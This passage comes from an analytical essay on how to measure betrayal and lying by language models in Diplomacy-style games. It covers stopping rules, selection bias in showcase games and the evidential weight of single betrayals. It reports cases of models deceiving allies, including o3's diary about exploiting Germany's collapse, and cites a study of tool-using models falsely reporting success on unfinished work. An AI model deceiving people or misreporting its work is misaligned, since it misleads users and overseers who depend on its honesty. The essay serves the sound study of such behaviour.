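*SocialGym* has random players play each game to measure how much it favours one side, then subtracts that advantage from the models' results. The random games cost about $50. A similar adjustment for Diplomacy could use games in which one cheap model plays every country. These would be more informative than random games, since random players cannot negotiate, and 42 of them would cost about $86.

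Researchers should adjust only for things settled before the model's first move, such as its starting country, its opponents or the strength of a saved position. They should not adjust for the number of supply centres it holds when it makes each promise, because that number depends partly on its earlier behavior. Suppose a treacherous model grows quickly by attacking its allies, and large countries break more promises whichever model plays them, because they have more opportunities for betrayal. Adjusting for size would attribute part of the model's treachery to the size of its country, making the model look more loyal than it is.

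### Using public games

Labelling existing games is far cheaper than playing new ones. At V4.1 Flash's price, finding and checking one player's promises in 240 games would cost about $28. Li and colleagues similarly used a judge model to label negotiation tactics in human games.

Softmax's league for language-model players is another possible source of games. It had reached round 475, which had one seven-player game, but the site shows only recent rounds, so a researcher might have to save games as they appear. The players are also programs that people submit, and two programs built on the same model may have very different instructions.

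These differences make it risky to compare models using pooled games, since each model may have played in a different harness. Pooled games are safer to use for planning how many games to run. Two hundred and forty games, grouped by model, would give the typical standard deviation between games to within about 9%, whereas an estimate from eight games could be wrong by a factor of two.

### Stopping early

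A researcher could save money by checking the results as the games come in and stopping once the difference is significant, but this produces too many false findings unless the test accounts for the repeated checks. If two models betray equally often and the researcher tests for a difference at the 5% level after 21, 42 and 63 games, the chance of at least one significant result is 10.7%, and it rises further with more checks.

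Medical researchers solved this problem decades ago by requiring stronger evidence at the early checks. One common method, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, uses these limits for three equally spaced checks:

| Games per model | Stop if the p-value is below |
|---|---|
| 21 | 0.0005 |
| 42 | 0.014 |
| 63 | 0.045 |

The overall chance of a false positive remains 5%. All three checks come after complete rotations, so each model has by then played every country equally often.

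With 50 promises per game and ρ = 0.1, this plan has about a 90% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 40% and 50%. A study with a fixed size needs 61 games per model for the same power. The plan uses about 49 on average, or about 28 if the rates are 40% and 60%. If the models don't differ, it nearly always uses all 63. The researcher can save some of that expense by also stopping when a significant result has become very unlikely. This doesn't increase the risk of a false positive, but it slightly reduces the study's power.

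Other methods allow a check after every game but give wider intervals. Stopping when the money runs out is harmless as long as the budget didn't depend on the results, but asking for more because the p-value is 0.07 is another unplanned check.

A study that stops early will usually exaggerate the difference between models, as other small studies with significant results do. A study can stop after 21 games only if the observed gap is at least 18 points. Such a result is good evidence about which model breaks more promises, but estimating how many more it breaks requires more games.

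## What a single showcase game can show

One recorded game can prove that a model is capable of an elaborate betrayal. It is weak evidence of how often the model betrays, and weaker if someone chose the game because it was dramatic. Yet the best-known descriptions of models playing Diplomacy, which portray OpenAI's o3 as a schemer and Anthropic's Claude as a pacifist, come largely from stories about individual games.

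### The 2025 showcase

When Every launched *AI Diplomacy* in June 2025, it listed 18 models, with seven playing at a time. Public accounts differ on the number of games. Every's newsletter mentions "dozens", and the launch post on Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products, "countless games". Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025) reports 15. These accounts may cover different sets of games, and none gives the number of games any particular model played.

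Fifteen games have 105 player slots, so the 18 models would have played just under six games each on average. With 36 games, the average would rise to 14.

Three stories about o3 could all describe the same game, since Gemini 2.5 Pro played Germany in each. According to the newsletter, o3 played Italy in one game and spent more than 40 game years assuring Germany of its friendship while planning Germany's downfall. The newsletter also describes o3 leading a coalition against Germany, secretly protecting Germany from elimination and then winning the game. Firstpost adds a diary entry in which o3 recorded that it had misled Germany.

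The evidence about Claude is thinner. The launch post claims that Claude Opus 4 "refused to betray anyone", even when it was losing. Firstpost describes a game in which Claude began as Gemini's ally, but o3 talked it into switching sides, supposedly to reach a four-way draw, then eliminated it and won. Firstpost doesn't name the Claude version, and Every's list includes three Claude models. If it was Opus 4, and it broke a promise to Gemini by switching, this one game refutes the launch post's claim.

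The claim that o3 won often is better supported. Firstpost calls o3 the overwhelming winner, though it gives no count, and credits Gemini 2.5 Pro with one win. A player with a one-in-seven chance of winning each game would win six or more out of 15 only about 1% of the time. But frequent wins are evidence that o3 played well, not that it was treacherous. Every's subtitle links winning to treachery, and that link seems to rest mainly on o3. Firstpost also describes Llama 4 Maverick as good at planning betrayals, but mentions no win for it.

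Later coverage described the models' characters more vividly but reported no new games. Xataka On's *A programmer had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other AI models play* calls o3 "Machiavellian" and Claude Opus 4 a self-destructive pacifist. It also gives the length as 40 turns instead of 40 game years, which is half as long. *The Secret Agenda* (2025), a research paper on strategic lying by language models, discusses the showcase alongside several benchmarks, although it notes that the project was not a study.

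### The opposite claim in 2026

According to a claim posted online in September 2026, Claude models lie and betray more than any other family, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wins without doing either. This reverses the roles in the 2025 games, but no primary source, number of games or definition of lying seems to be available, so the claim can't be weighed against those games as a finding.

Both halves of the claim could be true. *Six Hours as a Weekend Dictator* (Carter, 2026) reports that people in the competitive Diplomacy scene believe elite players can win without lying, so a strong model might too. In *Four Bridges*, the game about a deadly room, Claude models were deceptive more often than GPT models.

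However, the ranking changes with the task. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested whether models that use software tools deceive people when under pressure, for example by reporting success on unfinished work. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of deception. GPT-6 Astra had few cases, and Claude Opus 5 had none among the runs that the judge could decide, although it was deceptive in every run of the original *Four Bridges* game.

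GPT-6 Astra can deceive. Blanco (2026) reports in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* that it finished first in Patel's Blood on the Clocktower benchmark, in which the evil team has to lie.

### What could explain the reversal

Suppose the September claim did come from real games. At least five things could explain why it contradicts the 2025 story:

| Explanation | Data that would test it |
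|---|---|
| Newer models behave differently | Old and new versions playing in the same harness with the same prompt |
| The prompt changed | The same versions playing with the old prompt and the new one |
| The measure changed | One set of games scored by both definitions of betrayal |
| The line-up changed | The same versions playing against both sets of opponents, with the countries rotated |
| Chance | Results for every game played, including those nobody wrote about |

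The first explanation is the most natural, since every model in the 2025 showcase is now old. But Claude's reputation has also changed without a change of version. In the simulated nuclear crises in King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, Claude was the "master" at building a reputation and then exploiting it. When little was at stake, it nearly always did what it had signalled. As the conflict grew more serious, it went further than it had signalled, but only in scenarios without a deadline. A news summary in FeedBagel's *AI Models Compete in Diplomacy Strategy Game Simulation* identifies this model as Claude Sonnet 4, which was also one of Every's 18 models. So one version could have contributed to both reputations.

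Prompts can certainly have effects of this size, as Every's experience with GPT-5 showed.

The choice of measure could reverse the ranking of models even if the games were identical. Suppose model A makes 60 promises and breaks 15, while model B makes 20 and breaks 10. A has betrayed more often, but B has the higher betrayal rate (50% against 25%). The result also depends on which lies count. In their study of announced actions, Shi and colleagues separate lies that benefit the liar without making the group worse off from lies that benefit the liar at the group's expense. A measure that counts only false statements would also miss omissions. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player war game, models announced 41% of their tank production but only 14% of their silo building. They may have been concealing the silos, or they may simply have forgotten to mention them.

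Every's newsletter notes that DeepSeek's R1 changed personality depending on its country. Rotating the models through the countries removes this kind of effect. The format of the game also matters. *So Long Sucker* reports 162 games among four models, played in January 2026. It is named after a game that John Nash and three colleagues designed in 1950, in which a player must eventually betray an ally to win. The models' ranking reversed when only the game's length changed.

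A small experiment could separate the first two explanations. Claude Opus 4 and a current Claude model would each play with the 2025 prompt and with a newer one, against the same opponents. Fourteen games per combination, with each country played twice, should be enough to detect a 20-point difference in betrayal rates between any two combinations, assuming 50 promises per game and a correlation of 0.1. The 56 games would cost roughly $1,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices with cheap opponents. The experiment is possible only if Anthropic still offers Claude Opus 4.

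### How often chance produces a traitor

Chance needs no change in the models at all. Imagine seven identical models, each with a 30% chance of committing a dramatic betrayal in any game, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does so is 0.7⁷, or 8%, so 92% of games contain at least one traitor. The chance of exactly one is

7 × 0.3 × 0.7⁶ = 25%

In a quarter of games, exactly one of the seven models is a traitor, although all seven have the same disposition. An observer who watched only one such game would wrongly conclude that the models differ in character. The same model has only a 3.5% chance of being the sole traitor in the next game.

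Real betrayals aren't independent, because one often provokes another. That probably makes lone traitors somewhat rarer, but it doesn't make the traitor's identity any more informative.

A few games per model don't solve the problem. Suppose 18 identical models play six games each, close to the average for 15 games of *AI Diplomacy*. Each model has a 12% chance of playing all six without betraying anyone and a 7% chance of betraying someone in at least four. On average, about two of the 18 would look like pacifists and one like a habitual schemer. Identical models would therefore often show similar apparent differences in character, though o3 and Claude may still differ.

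### What one betrayal is worth as evidence

Suppose a model's chance of betraying an ally in a game is either 60% or 40%, and both seem equally likely before any games are played. The model then betrays an ally in the first game. This result is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the chance is 60%, so the odds in favour of 60% are now 1.5 to 1. The probability that 60% is the correct figure has therefore risen from 50% to 60%.

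A game without a betrayal moves the odds back by the same factor. After b games with a betrayal and k games without one, the odds are

1.5^(b − k) to 1

A researcher who wants odds of at least 20 to 1 therefore needs eight more games of one kind than of the other, because 1.5⁷ is about 17 and 1.5⁸ is about 26. If the true chance is 60% and the researcher stops as soon as the lead reaches eight in either direction, they will reach the right answer 96% of the time, and the average final lead will be 8 × (0.96 − 0.04), or about 7.4. The lead grows by an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per game, so the average number of games is 7.4/0.2 = 37.

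Larger differences show up much sooner:

| Possible chances of betrayal per game | Odds after one betrayal | Lead needed for 20 to 1 | Average number of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or 40% | 1.5 to 1 | 8 | 37 |
| 70% or 30% | 2.3 to 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 80% or 20% | 4 to 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 90% or 10% | 9 to 1 | 2 | 2.4 |

A single game can't show how much more often one model betrays its allies than another. A handful of games would be enough to tell o3 and Claude apart if o3 betrayed an ally in nine games out of ten and Claude in only one, but nobody knows in advance whether the difference is that large.

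### Memorable games

These odds apply to a game chosen at random, but people show the games that are worth watching.

Suppose a model betrays an ally dramatically in either 50% or 5% of its games. A betrayal in a randomly chosen game is 10 times as likely at the 50% rate as at the 5% rate. But suppose the publisher runs 36 games and always shows one with a dramatic betrayal if there is one. At the 50% rate, there will almost certainly be one to show. At the 5% rate, the chance is still 84%, since 1 − 0.95³⁶ = 0.84. A betrayal in the game shown is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely at the 50% rate (1/0.84), which makes it weak evidence for that rate.

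The two cases differ only in the 35 games the audience doesn't see, so the best remedy is to publish how many games were played and how many contained a betrayal. A publisher could also commit to showing a particular game before it starts, although that game might be dull to watch.

Liang (2026) is more open about the numbers in *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You*, which describes memorable moments but also includes an appendix of data. Eleven models played 30 rounds of a simple battle game, at a total cost of $482. Grok 4.1 Fast won 43% of the games, or 13 wins, with a 95% interval from 27% to 61%. With 11 players, an average model would win 9%, so Grok's advantage is clear.

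The fact that three models never won is less informative. The ten models other than Grok shared 17 wins, and even if all ten were equally strong, one or two would probably have won none. Liang also describes Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the friendly player that kept proposing teams, which fits the 2025 picture of Claude but doesn't show whether it kept its promises.

### Private diaries

The models' private notes are the most persuasive evidence in these showcases because they show more than the orders alone. For example, o3 wrote that it was ready to "exploit German collapse", which rules out the innocent explanation that it meant to help Germany and made a mistake with its orders.

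Experiments confirm that private plans are informative. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues found that when models broke an announcement in the most deceptive conditions, they had already planned to do so more than 90% of the time. The researchers could calculate that percentage only because they compared plans with actions across thousands of decisions. One diary entry helps to explain one decision, but it doesn't show how many similar decisions went the other way.

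Diaries also provide many entries to choose quotations from. If seven players each write one entry per phase, a 50-phase game produces 350 entries, and 15 games produce 5,250. If one entry in a thousand sounded sinister by chance, about five would be available to quote.

### What one game can establish

One game can be enough to show that a model is capable of a behavior. If o3 deliberately misled an ally for years in a single game, it is capable of doing so, even if it plays every later game honestly. If the behavior would be dangerous outside a game, one instance may justify precautions before anyone knows how often it happens.

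A single game can prove that a behavior is possible only if there is a complete record of the exact model version, the full prompt, the messages, the diary and the orders. The prompt should be checked to make sure it didn't ask for the behavior. If it told every model to deceive its rivals, the game proves that o3 can follow that instruction well, which is a different finding. A game in which Claude betrays nobody proves much less, since Claude may have had no good opportunity.

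A single game can also expose faults in the harness. If a message from France to Italy reaches Germany instead, that one example proves the software has a bug. Reading a whole game closely is probably the best way to find such errors, and it should come before any large study, because the same bug could spoil every game.

Finally, a showcase can suggest what to test. Every's newsletter describes how QwQ-32B, playing England, wrote 300-word messages and was eliminated early. Perhaps long messages harm a player, or QwQ-32B was weak or unlucky. A researcher could test this by limiting message length in half of the games. o3's last-minute betrayal of its coalition suggests a test that needs less compute. Researchers could replay the turn before the betrayal 100 times, as in the critical state analysis of Duffy and colleagues, to see whether o3 nearly always betrays the coalition from that position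 or did so once by chance.

### Wording for one game, ten games and a hundred

The newsletter was careful in one respect, since it introduced o3's deception of Germany with the words "in one run". The overstatement came with the general descriptions, such as the claim that Claude models "couldn't abandon their collaborative instincts". The following wordings use invented results for a model A that breaks 40% of its promises. The intervals assume 50 promises per game and a correlation of 0.1 between them:

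| Games | Wording that the data support | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "In one game, model A promised Germany peace while its diary planned an attack." | "Model A is a schemer." |
| 10 | "In ten games against these opponents, model A broke 40% of its promises. Its long-run rate against them is probably between 28% and 52%." | "Model A betrays more than model B, which broke 30%." |
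| 98 | "In 98 games, with the countries rotated and several kinds of opponent, model A broke 40% of its promises (95% interval 37% to 43%)." | "This company's models are treacherous." |

The last row uses 98 games because that is 14 complete rotations of the seven countries. With 98 games per model, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 7 points between two models, which is enough for most comparisons a reader would care about. The results would still apply only to the model versions and prompts tested.

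Words such as "never" and "undefeated" should appear with the number of games played. *Age of LLM* does this well when it describes GPT-5.5 as undefeated "over only 7 matches". A model that loses a third of its matches would still go undefeated in seven about 6% of the time.
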